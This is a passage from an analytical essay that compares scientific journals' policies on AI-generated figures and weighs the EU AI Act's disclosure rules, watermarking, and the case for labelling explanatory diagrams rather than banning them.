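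Origin matters much more for evidence images. A SynthID watermark in a supposed micrograph would give an editor a strong reason to demand the original data. A microscope that digitally signed its images when it recorded them would be even more useful, because an honest author could then show that a picture came from the instrument, though not that it showed the right sample.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the image is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving providers more time to add marks for generators already on the market.

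Under the Act, a deepfake resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake clinical photograph could fit that definition, but a pathway diagram almost certainly doesn't, so this rule doesn't require an author to label one. The Act doesn't require either image to be accurate. It waives the disclosure duty for AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility, but it has no such waiver for deepfakes.

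### Strict rules or permissive ones?

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editorial board refused to publish images or videos made with generative AI. The board argued that such images undermine transparency, verification and attribution, and it also cited consent, according to Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos*. The Science journals began accepting AI-assisted text that year but still required the editors' explicit permission for generated images, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. The two chemists who want to ban AI drawings of molecules argue that the drawings are often wrong and that students learn from them.

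On the permissive side, *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) explains that Elsevier distinguishes conceptual diagrams from images that represent research evidence. Chen argues that generated figures can speed up scientific communication without loss of integrity if authors disclose them and control their quality. Chen's paper promotes a drawing service, and its survey of publishers should be read with care. It describes Springer Nature's restrictions in January 2026 as partial, but according to the publisher's own page early that year, it refused generated images apart from the three exceptions.

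*Nature*'s concern about verification is decisive for images used as evidence but much weaker for explanatory ones, because anyone with the paper can compare a schematic with the text. Elsevier is right to treat the two differently. But as the chemists point out, explanatory diagrams can also do harm, so allowing AI-generated ones makes sense only if someone checks them against the text.

Another objection concerns attribution and consent. Developers train image generators on other people's pictures, often without permission, which may be unfair even if the resulting diagrams are perfectly accurate. A publisher could reasonably keep a ban for this reason, but the ban is unlikely to improve accuracy much when the publisher can't tell who is breaking it.

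For accuracy alone, allowing explanatory AI images with a caption disclosure and PLOS's question looks better than banning them. Honest authors can admit what they did, reviewers learn which figures need attention, and editors can see whether the figures were really checked. This is a judgment about incentives, since *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* finds much clearer evidence that AI policies have spread than that they work. A journal could test it by asking half of its authors only for a disclosure and the other half for an account of how they checked each generated figure, then having specialists count the errors in each group's figures.
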